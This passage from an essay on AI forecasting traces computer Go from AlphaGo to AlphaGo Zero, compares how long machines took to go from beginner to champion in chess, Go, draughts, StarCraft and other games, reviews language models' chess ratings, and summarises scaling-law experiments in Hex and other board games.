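Hearn calculated when machines would reach Kim's level, which is slightly easier than beating the best player, so his error was a little larger than the table shows. Yamashita's was the closest of the dated forecasts, partly because two errors cancelled. He did not foresee the years without progress or the jump that made up for them.

### How AlphaGo worked

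AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. The program kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two main neural networks. The policy network takes a position and estimates the probability that a strong player would choose each legal move. The value network estimates who will win from that position.

DeepMind trained the networks in stages. The policy network first learned to predict experts' moves from a large collection of games played on KGS. It then played against versions of itself and adjusted its choices to win more often, a method called reinforcement learning. The value network learned from self-play games to predict the winner from a single position. Irpan calculates that training took about a month in total on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once.

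During a game, the policy network directs the search towards a few plausible moves instead of all 250 or so. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. The value network gave Go programmers the evaluation function they had lacked since the 1960s, without requiring them to write down what makes a position good.

Without search, the policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, while the best earlier network had won 11%. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of about 660 points. Irpan credits self-play for the improvement, because before self-play training the new network predicted experts' moves hardly better than DeepMind's 2014 network, with 55.4% correct against 55.2%.

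### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by 5–0. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap on a full-sized board. Fan won two of five informal games played with less thinking time. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016. *Game over* (Le Roux, 2016) quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the program had been "stronger than perhaps we were expecting".

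DeepMind had already arranged a match with Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and opinions were divided. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved checkers, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that he would bet on Lee Sedol but thought AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance. The computer scientist Bart Selman told the Future of Life Institute in *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) that superhuman play now seemed quite likely to be within reach.

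AlphaGo won the match in Seoul 4–1 in March 2016, and Lee won the fourth game. That score corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points, compared with 58 for Deep Blue in 1997, though five games are too few to measure the gap precisely.

### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

On the day DeepMind announced Fan's defeat, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took it as a sign that human intelligence might be less complicated than people thought, and that the neural networks of the time might use some of its basic principles. He also saw it as evidence against the view that progress always follows a smooth exponential curve and that new ideas never cause sudden jumps.

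Miles Brundage, who studied AI forecasting, replied to such claims in an essay shortly before the Lee match. He accepted that AlphaGo was an impressive achievement, but argued that much of the jump came from resources nobody had previously devoted to Go. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on it, a large collection of games and far more hardware than its rivals. His *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) had proposed tracking separate records for different levels of resources, instead of a single best performance. By that standard, comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes a large company's record with a small team's.

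#### The evidence on hardware

Brundage's main evidence came from DeepMind's tests, in which AlphaGo had two seconds per move on machines of various sizes. With 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, it was rated about 2200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. With 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, it was rated well over 3000. The extra hardware alone took it from amateur to professional strength, so Brundage suggested that humans occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. He added that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step.

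Most of this gain, however, came from a small amount of extra hardware. The version that played Fan used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, and it won 77% of games against a version on a single machine with 48 processors and eight GPUs. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 210 points for 22 times as many GPUs, or 47 points per doubling. The remaining gain of roughly 600 points therefore came from the increase from one GPU to eight, or about 200 points per doubling.

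The cluster therefore explains little of AlphaGo's lead over other programs. In the mailing-list thread *Game Over* (2016), Yamashita estimated that the cluster version was 1,200 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Without the 210 points that the cluster added, the single-machine version would still be about 1,000 points ahead. Facebook's program darkfmcts3 used up to 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single machine, but had reached only 5 dan on KGS. This comparison weakens Brundage's argument about hardware but supports the one about team size, because one or two people had written darkfmcts3.

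Brundage wanted to see Crazy Stone run on a cluster like DeepMind's, but nobody ran that test. Even this would not have fully separated the effects of hardware and software, for the reason Christiano gave about chess. The older Go programs could not benefit from hundreds of GPUs, and neural networks made that hardware useful.

Brundage also projected AlphaGo's rating for the Lee match. He assumed that the relation between GPUs and ratings would continue, and extended it from two seconds per move to about five minutes. That is 150 times as much calculation, or 7.2 doublings. At 47 points per doubling, this adds about 340 points, enough to lift a program rated well over 3000 to around 3500, the value on his chart and about Lee's level. He expected DeepMind's improvements to the program to add more, and gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. AlphaGo's 4–1 win corresponds to a performance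 rating of about 3740, so the projection was some 240 points too low, an error in the direction he had expected.

#### Other programs after AlphaGo

If AlphaGo had depended mainly on its cluster, other teams should have needed years to match it. In March 2016 another team's program, Zen, beat the 9-dan professional Koichi Kobayashi with a three-stone handicap, and in June it beat Yoko Takemiya, a 6 dan, with two stones. Uberdude, in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC*, called the June win a first for a commercially available program. In November a version of Zen with neural networks, running on 44 processor cores and four GPUs, lost 2–1 to Cho Chikun on even terms. Zen had gone from a four-stone handicap to an even game in nine months, after almost four years without progress.

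The rapid progress of these programs shows that no huge machine was necessary once the methods were known. But the programs followed methods that DeepMind had published, so their progress does not show that other teams would have found the methods as quickly by themselves. Irpan found AlphaGo very impressive but not surprising, because he thought specialists could already see those methods coming. DeepMind's 2014 paper had ended with an early attempt to combine a move-predicting network with search, and the obvious next step was to make the combination fast enough.

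### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

From December 2016 to January 2017, a new version of DeepMind's AlphaGo, later called AlphaGo Master, won 60 fast online games in a row against professionals. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. It ran on a single machine with four chips that Google designed for neural networks.

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and learned only from the rules and games against itself. Within 40 days it surpassed every earlier version, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke, equivalent to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Brundage had written that nobody could know how much AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games until DeepMind trained it without them. Since AlphaGo Zero became stronger without any, human games cannot explain why Go programs became superhuman,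 although they may have helped DeepMind get there sooner.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses the same result to date when a program became stronger overall than the best human. Three wins over Ke do not prove that AlphaGo Master was the better player. But if Master would have won more than 11% of a long series against him, AlphaGo Zero should beat him more than half the time, so she takes 2017 as a reasonable date. The argument assumes that results between programs carry over to games against people, but the margin is large enough that the date would hold even if this assumption were well off.

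### The size of the jump

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still describes AlphaGo's victory as coming a decade before many experts thought possible, though Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of what experts expected. Toby Manning, who refereed the match with Fan, reported a general feeling among Go players that it would take about ten more years, which was close to Coulom's guess. Neither Manning nor Coulom had extrapolated a measured trend.

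The handicap games give several dates when programs should have matched top professionals, depending on which trend one extends.

| Trend | Gain per year | Date of drawing level | AlphaGo's win over Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handicap games, August 2008 to March 2012 | 1.4 stones | early 2015 | 1 year late |
| Grace's long-run rate, from Zen's four-stone win | 1 stone | March 2016 | on time |
| Handicap games, November 1997 to March 2012 | 0.7 stones | spring 2017 | 1 year early |
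| Handicap games, March 2012 to March 2015 | none | never | no finite figure |
| Hearn's estimate, hardware only | 0.25 stones | 2040 | 24 years early |

The third line allows for the different ranks of the human opponents. HandTalk's win in 1997 puts it at about 5 or 6 kyu, and Zen's in 2012 puts it between 5 and 6 dan, ten grades higher after fourteen years. Each line assumes that one stone means the same amount of progress at every level. Each also rests on a few games, so an error of a year or two either way would be unsurprising.

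AlphaGo was clearly a discontinuity compared with the best programs of 2012 to 2015, because it played professionals without the four-stone handicap those programs needed. At Grace's rate, a gain of four stones would take four years. The rating gap of 1,200 points equals about six and a half stones by Hearn's conversion, or about six and a half years, but ratings from games between programs tend to exaggerate such gaps. Both estimates are shorter than the decade that Yudkowsky claimed.

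Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, saw the same break in ratings on a server where programs play one another. On the full-sized board, ratings rose slowly from 2006 to 2012 and were much higher by 2016. The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so the graph can't show whether the rise was sudden or spread over those years. On the 9-by-9 board, where programs were already strong, he saw little improvement.

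The win over Lee fit the longer trend, because AlphaGo made up in one step the progress that programs had failed to make since 2012. Programs moved ahead of the trend only afterwards. DeepMind estimated that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero's further 360 points are worth about two more. Adding the earlier version's lead over Lee puts AlphaGo Zero about six stones above the best human by October 2017. At Grace's rate, programs would have been between one and two stones above by then. These figures put AlphaGo Zero four or five years ahead of the long-run trend, though comparisons between versions of one program probably overstate the lead.

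## How long machines took to pass from beginner to champion in different games

According to AI Impacts, chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, going from the level of a beginner to above the best player. Grace gives more than 30 years for Go. When programs cross this range slowly, people can watch them improve for decades, but if the crossing is fast, a program that loses to beginners one year might beat the champion the next.

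### Where each crossing starts and ends

The chess figure covers 1957 to 2006, when Rybka's rating passed the human record. In 1957 the Bernstein Chess Program, apparently the first complete chess program, had a rating of about 800. That rating comes from a chart by Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source for it. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, before any complete program existed.

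For Go, Grace relied on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, and from a Go wiki. These guesses put programs above beginner level by 1987, but Fotland warned that the early data were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments. Programs could have passed beginner level much later. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* defines beginners as players between 30 and 20 kyu, and Gailly's win over HandTalk in 1998 implied that the program was still below 20 kyu. Counted from 1998 to 2017, the passage from beginner to champion took 19 years.

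*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that machines took about 38 years to go from beginner to champion at English draughts, or checkers. It relies mostly on Wikipedia and warns of discrepancies there. In 1956 Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a program on television that could easily beat novices. In 1994 Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook became champion without having won a match against him, so the draws show rough equality at most.

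Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that machines took about 21 years to pass from beginner to champion in StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. Programmers told him it had probably been possible since 1998 to write a program that could beat someone who had just learned the game. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, a strong professional, 5–0. However, AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, while the 1998 date is for the original game.

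Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agreed. DeepMind limited a later version to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, that version outperformed 99.8% of players, which does not mean it could beat the best.

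The figures for backgammon and poker are rougher. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimated that machines took about two decades in backgammon, but didn't name the tests that marked the start and end. Grace also thought progress in poker had been as slow as in chess. Machines reached champion level in poker later, and *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites papers from 2018 and 2019 on two superhuman programs, Libratus for two-player poker and Pluribus for games with more players.

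Machines progressed much faster at Atari video games. Brundage found that programs were close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016 their median score across the games was well above the human level, and the mean was about six times that level.

| Game | Start test | End test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of about 800, 1957 | Rating above any human's, 2006 | about 49 |
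| English draughts | Beats novices, 1956 | Draws six games with the champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Better than a beginner, before 1987 | Probably stronger than the best player, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beats a new player, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | about 21 |
| Backgammon | Not stated | Not stated | about 20 |
| Poker, two players | Not stated | Beats top professionals, by 2018 | perhaps 40 |
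| Atari games | Near the human score, about 2014 | Median well above the human score, by 2016 | about 2 |

The times for chess, Go and poker end with superhuman play, but those for draughts and StarCraft end before a machine had clearly surpassed the best human. The Atari time is the least comparable, because the human score in such tests comes from a games tester, and the best players score far more.

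### Grace's argument from slow crossings

Chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players, and Go programs were following a similar course. In January 2015, Grace cited this record against the view that AI would go from the level of an ordinary person to that of Einstein almost at once, which some writers expected because human brains are so alike. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill.

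From this she inferred that a general AI would take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. If it combined many narrow skills, each crossing the human range slowly and at a different time, its overall performance would not rise much faster than the separate skills. She also saw no clear reason why a single general method should progress faster than narrow ones.

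Grace had doubts about the evidence herself. The games used different algorithms, but the underlying problems were so similar that all of them "could easily all be exceptions". She also suggested that human thinking might benefit more from extra computing power than chess programs do, and made a rough calculation:

- The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
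- Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so a doubling would raise intelligence by about two standard deviations.
- One standard deviation of chess strength is about 300 rating points. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation, doubling the brain adds about 300 points.

Grace estimated that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware. At that rate they would need 33 to 67 doublings to cross a range of 2,000 points, while a machine that scaled like a brain would need about seven. The brain estimate applies a weak correlation among ordinary brains to a brain twice the usual size, and Grace called each of the correlations she used problematic. Her forecast still depends on the gain per doubling, because a method that gains more from each doubling would cross the range sooner.

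### Is the human range narrow?

AlphaGo's gains from extra hardware suggested to Brundage that human players span only a narrow range of possible skill. Results on Atari games seemed to fit this view, since programs usually became superhuman soon after they reached human level.

His observation about hardware is compatible with Grace's about time. AlphaGo's largest version used 280 times as many graphics processors as its smallest. A rich company can buy that increase in a day, but if computer speed doubles every two years, anyone who waits for faster machines will wait about 16 years for it. A well-funded project can therefore cross the same part of the range of human skill much faster than a hobbyist can.

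In chess the human range also looks wide compared with what lies below it. If AI Impacts' dates are right, the first complete program already played like a beginner, so programs spent no time below the human range. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) suggests this is because the worst human players may be about as bad at chess as anyone can be. The brain did not evolve for chess, and a beginner may be using very little of its power.

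Training may explain much of the rest. A reader who commented on Grace's post pointed out that a chess champion is both intelligent and highly trained, so the distance from beginner to champion reflects differences in both intelligence and training. The reader compared the champion to a language model that learns general English and then studies British history. Researchers might need twenty years to build a general model that matches the specialised one without the extra study, but that time would be a poor measure of differences in general ability. The reader proposed holding special training constant and varying only general ability. The reader added that people may choose competitive games because practice improves play so much.

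A result from outside games fits this objection. In ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, machines took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts (2020). People can learn the categories fairly quickly, whereas chess champions usually start as children and train for many years. A single case proves little, but machines did pass through the human range faster in a task where training separates people less.

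AI Impacts accepted that general intelligence might behave differently from board games because it depends less on training. It also warned against inferring much from the width of the human range. Harmful mutations make some people worse at any task, just as breaking a random part makes a machine worse, however hard it is to build a better brain. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. The wide range of human chess ability therefore does not refute the claim that a small change in design could take a machine from the bottom of that range to the top. The decades that programs took to do so are better evidence, but only about the methods and resources that people used.

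### Compute, methods and effort

Growth in computing power explains much of how programs rose from beginner to champion. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year, or 2,000 points in 40 years. Go programs gained about one stone a year, and the best professionals are 28 to 38 stones stronger than a beginner, depending on whether the beginner starts at 20 or 30 kyu. Grace estimates that hardware supplied about half the gain in both games, so without faster machines, the rise might have taken twice as long in either game.

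Computing power explains the differences between games less well. Draughts is simpler than chess, so a program should need a less powerful computer to match the champion. If a title match marks the end point for both games, draughts programs finished in 1994 and chess programs in 1997. AI Impacts' figures suggest a gap of 11 years, but they use a stricter end test for chess. Atari programs took about two years. Hardware speed perhaps doubled in that time, so faster machines can hardly explain such quick progress.

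A new method is the more likely explanation for the pace in Atari games. DeepMind showed in 2013 that neural networks could learn these games by trial and error, and the same approach soon worked on most of them. In Go, Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks made a large difference for a few years, but they mattered less over the whole climb from beginner to champion, since AlphaGo Zero finished only four or five years ahead of the long-run trend. Chess programs made almost the entire climb with one basic method, alpha-beta search, which programmers kept refining.

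The effect of effort is harder to isolate because DeepMind, which completed the crossings in Go and StarCraft and led the work on Atari, brought a large team, new methods and a lot of hardware to each. The best evidence comes from Go, where the program Zen improved rapidly after DeepMind published its methods. This suggests that a large team was more important for finding the methods than for using them. The number of years a crossing took is also a poor measure of effort, since it includes years when hardly anyone worked on the game.

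Effort and method together probably explain the fast cases better than compute growth does, but seven games with such different tests are not enough to be sure.

### How the choice of dates changes the result

The time chess machines took to overtake people depends on the start and end points chosen. It was 31 years from MacHack-6, an average tournament player in 1966, to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, but 51 years from the 1957 program to the engines of 2008, which could probably score three points out of four against the best human.

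Estimates for Go vary even more. Slate Star Codex describes an 11-year-old who lost to HandTalk in 1997 after giving it 11 stones, and puts AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol about twenty years later. Counting from September 2015, before any program had beaten a professional on even terms, gives six months. The six-month period covers only a small part of the human range. The twenty-year period also leaves some of it out, because the children who played in these prize matches were trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan.

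People who already believe progress is fast or slow can therefore find dates to support their view. A fairer comparison would set the tests for beginner and champion level before looking at the results, for example winning 50% of games against someone with a month's practice and 75% against the top-ranked player. No set of figures for these games was compiled that way.

The choice of games also makes machines' progress from beginner to champion look slow. A Slate Star Codex reader remarked that people hold contests with computers only where both sides have a chance, so nobody holds one in compiling spreadsheets. The comparison therefore leaves out tasks that machines mastered immediately. Grace knew of cases that took years instead of decades, but described the clearest ones as particularly easy or narrow, such as arithmetic. A task may seem easy partly because machines learned it quickly,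 so setting such cases aside can favour her conclusion.

The age of a game creates a bias in the other direction. StarCraft came out in 1998, so its crossing could have lasted at most about twenty years by the time AlphaStar appeared. Chess is older than computers, so the game's age did not limit the length of its crossing.

### Language models at chess

General-purpose language models learn mainly from text, and their developers did not build them to play games. Early attempts to adapt them to chess failed because the models broke the rules. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained on chess that lost every game against the weakest setting of Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves. Yet the paper also cites a 2023 estimate that put the rating of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no special chess training, at about 1750.

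That model was an exception. Willison (2024) wrote in November that only OpenAI had produced a language model with any talent for chess, and he attributed this to OpenAI's training data. The prompt also made a large difference. GPT-4o played almost as well as the older model once it received three examples and had to repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next.

Language models' chess results from 2025 were mostly poor. Chessdom reported that OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play one another. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), o3 on a low-effort setting was the only model to outperform the average chess.com user, who is rated 611. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models, and none beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. Some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

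Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on finding the single best move in each of 100 new positions. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five people, rated from 1700 to 2400, each tried 20 of the puzzles and solved between 40% and 75%. All five did better than that model, even though their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set. However, 20 puzzles give only a rough measure of a player's ability.

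#### Game Arena's results

Game Arena gives a model the current position and all previous moves, but no list of legal ones. After an illegal move it allows three more attempts, and then the model loses the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 40 games between every pair of leading models from February 2026. They set the weakest model's rating at zero:

| Model | Chess rating within the group | Poker result, big blinds per 100 hands |
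|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10 |

These chess ratings form a separate pool, so Gemini's 1325 doesn't indicate how it would do against a human rated 1325. The gaps between models are still very large. A lead of 1,325 points corresponds to an expected score of more than 99.9%. The two Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries a game, while DeepSeek's needed more than five. Weaker models made most of their illegal moves later in the game, often by leaving their king in check.

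The poker results come from 900,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. The best chess model lost money at poker, and the best poker model came fourth at chess. Neither people nor specialist poker programs took part, so the results don't show whether any model plays nearly as well as Libratus. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) combines results from ten games into one ranking, but it also compares language models only with one another.

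#### Ratings on a human scale

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, played newer models against eight engines of known strength. From the results, they estimated the models' ratings on the scale of Lichess, a chess server where people are also rated.

| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN, a language model adapted to chess | 2697 |
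| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would be a strong club player on this scale, but would average less than one point in twenty games against the median grandmaster. Each model played only 32 games, so its rating could easily be 120 points too high or too low. The comparison probably overstates the models' relative strength, because the human ratings are for blitz, in which players have a few minutes for the whole game, whereas the models used high reasoning effort. Stockfish and other specialist engines are far stronger than all the humans and models in the table.

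Between the 1750 estimate for 2023 and Gemini's 2201 in 2026, the best general models gained about 150 points a year, three times the long-run pace of chess programs. But the two ratings come from different scales, and the 2023 model was unusually good for its time. The poor results in between are also evidence against a steady trend.

QUEEN advanced much faster. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to the neural network of Leela Chess Zero and trained it to explain its moves. In each round, the model analysed the positions after its most promising moves, and the team trained it on the combined explanations. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 in seven rounds. However, Leela was already a strong engine when training began, and Stockfish helped filter the training data. The model improved quickly because other people had already solved most of the problem, as with the Go programs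 that followed AlphaGo.

### Language models at other games

General models have improved even faster at Slay the Spire, a single-player card game. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that they win up to 20% of runs at the hardest setting. These win rates don't show when a model passed the average or the best human player, because they measure play against the game.

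*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each language model one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. Programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs. The short time limit, the model's ability, or both could explain the gap.

Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, gaining almost as much as people did. Ten playthroughs is far less than a chess champion's training, but unlike the dates for chess and Go, such tests can separate a model's initial ability from what it gains by practice.

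## 2017 to 2026: curves from controlled experiments, and what a rating leaves out

Hardware, budgets and ideas all improved during the decades in which chess and Go programs overtook people, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares the ratings of past chess programs with the computing power they used, and finds that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation. Software could have contributed more than the remaining 12% of the progress, because the programs that ran on faster machines were also newer, and a statistical fit can attribute the effects of both to computing power. In Hippke's tests of Stockfish at equal computing power, software accounted for a much larger share.

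An experimenter can separate the two by holding the method fixed and varying only the compute, as Ken Thompson did with Belle's search depth. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone, made similar experiments on training possible. DeepMind's AlphaZero applies the same procedure to other games. A neural network guides a tree search, then learns from the moves the search favored and the results of games against itself.

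### Jones's experiments with Hex

Andy Jones, who later used game curves in an argument about human work, ran the main experiment of this kind for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He chose Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules stay the same on a board of any size, so he could vary the game's difficulty as well as the compute.

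Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying their width, depth and length of training. He saved 2,800 copies during training and had every pair of copies for the same board size play 1,024 games. The best copies then played MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He set perfect play at a rating of zero, so weaker players have negative ratings. Chess engine rating lists have no such fixed point. The project took about 600 hours on consumer graphics cards.

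For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any network had reached. He called the resulting curve the compute frontier. On every board it starts flat at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. His fitted formula for the climb is

rating = 510 × log₁₀(*C*) − 430 × *b* − 4,400

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and *b* is the width of the board. Suppose someone has 10¹⁵ operations to spend on the 9×9 game:

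510 × 15 − 430 × 9 − 4,400 = −620

A network rated 620 points below perfect play should score about 2.7% against a perfect player. Ten times the compute raises the rating to −110 and the expected score to 35%. Under the formula, the rating reaches zero, which is perfect play, at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. In practice, Jones's fastest network took just under three hours on one graphics card to come within 50 points of perfect play on this board.

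Each extra cell of board width multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about seven. An 11×11 board should therefore take about 49 times as much compute as a 9×9 board, though MoHex could not be used to confirm that the play was perfect.

The formula is more reliable for orders of magnitude than for exact figures. Jones also rated the networks using only their games against one top network, because results between many players of different styles can distort ratings. The curves were noisier but had the same shape. Their fitted values implied that perfect play on the 9×9 board requires 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, three times the first estimate.

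Jones tested whether small boards could predict large ones by fitting the formula to the smaller boards alone and comparing its predictions with the results on the larger ones. The error started small and fell roughly exponentially with each board he added to the fit. He already had the large-board results, so this wasn't a true forecast. Still, a researcher with results from only the small boards would have come close to the right curve for the large ones.

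#### Training compute and compute per move

Jones's networks normally examined 64 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, he varied this from one to 512 and found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. A network that needed 64 positions per move would need only about four after ten times the training. He had expected that improving play would take much less extra compute during a game than in training, since a search has to solve only the position on the board while training has to improve play in every position.

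A training curve therefore applies only to a stated amount of search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives an extreme example. It describes a small chess network trained from random play in two and a half days on eight GPUs. The network's rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, measured against versions of Stockfish 13 with fixed amounts of search. That is an average gain of about 96 points for each doubling of search, with no further training.

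### Power laws in other games

A straight line on Jones's graph also means that strength grows as a fixed power of compute (a power law). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a lottery. Each player holds a number of tickets, and one draw decides the winner. A rating is 400 times the logarithm of that number, so a gain of 400 points means ten times as many tickets. In Hex, ten times the compute adds 510 points, so the number of tickets grows as compute to the power 510/400, or about 1.3.

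Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board each turn and try to line up five pieces. They trained AlphaZero-style networks of many sizes, six times each. In both games, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 until it neared perfect play. This agreement is notable because the games differ greatly in length and in the number of legal moves. However, the power is less than half the figure for Hex, and they could not explain the difference, which might come from the games or from the design of the networks.

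*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Because these games have no opponents, the researchers ran every trained program on the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

| Game | Rating points from ten times the training compute | Expected score against an opponent with half the compute |
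|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 71% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 60% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | about 150 | 56% |

Jones rounded the Hex figure to two thirds and noticed that a simple model gives the same number. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, the player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. He suggested that a network might hold a number of strategies proportional to its compute, but said the match could be a coincidence. The other games in the table make a coincidence more likely.

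#### A prediction at 100 times the compute

Zheng and colleagues ran the hardest test of such a curve. They fitted it to training runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, then trained new programs with ten and 100 times as many operations as the largest of those runs. At ten times, the prediction was 41 rating points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At 100 times, it was about 80 points too high in both games, an error equivalent to expecting a player to score 61% against an equal opponent. The games' own scores were much harder to extrapolate than the ratings.

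An error of 80 points is small relative to the ratings themselves, which were about 1,300 and 2,200 points above random play, but it is larger relative to the gains from the final tenfold increase in compute. For networks of the size the team's formulas recommended, that increase added about 210 points in Starpilot and only about 120 in Craftax, where the curve predicted 224. Returns from extra compute may already have been shrinking, as Heinz found for search depth in chess.

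#### Games where the law fails

In Oware, a West African game of capturing seeds, Neumann and Gros found that ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. A large network can represent any strategy that a small one can, so something had gone wrong in training. Neumann and Gros first suspected the way the program encoded the board.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in checkers and proposed a different cause. Oware and checkers both remove pieces until few remain, so thousands of different games end in the same handful of simple positions. These positions become some of the most common in the training data, even though a short search could solve them. In Oware, larger networks judged the endings better and the openings worse. The largest network improved at openings at first, then lost much of what it had learned about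 them. Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, so the explanation is incomplete.

In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. They think the programs had learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more points, and had stopped fighting the enemies outside. Switching skills did not require a larger network, and the smaller one could practise more with the same compute. They concluded that scaling laws need not exist for every game.

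### What these curves can forecast

Within the range where it holds, a curve of this kind can be used to predict how strong a program will be for a given method and budget, which the historical trends could not do. It can also help decide how to spend that budget. Neumann and Gros calculated that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero might have needed networks up to 100 times larger to make the best use of their training compute. Their calculation assumes that a law found in Connect Four also holds for Go and chess. Larger networks would also have been slower in play.

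To turn a compute estimate into a date, a forecaster must also predict when someone will use that much compute. By Jones's formula, perfect play on an 11×11 board takes 49 times the compute of a 9×9 board, or 5.6 doublings. If speeds double every two years, the wait for a graphics card that can do the job in three hours is about eleven years, but someone who runs the old card for six days can have the result next week.

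New methods are even harder to allow for. Hearn's forecast for Go rested on a measured gain per doubling, but it was 24 years too late because DeepMind changed the method. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports training plateaus that suggest changing the method rather than training for longer. Neumann and Gros expected that just improving the training settings might alter their exponents, as had already happened with similar laws for language models.

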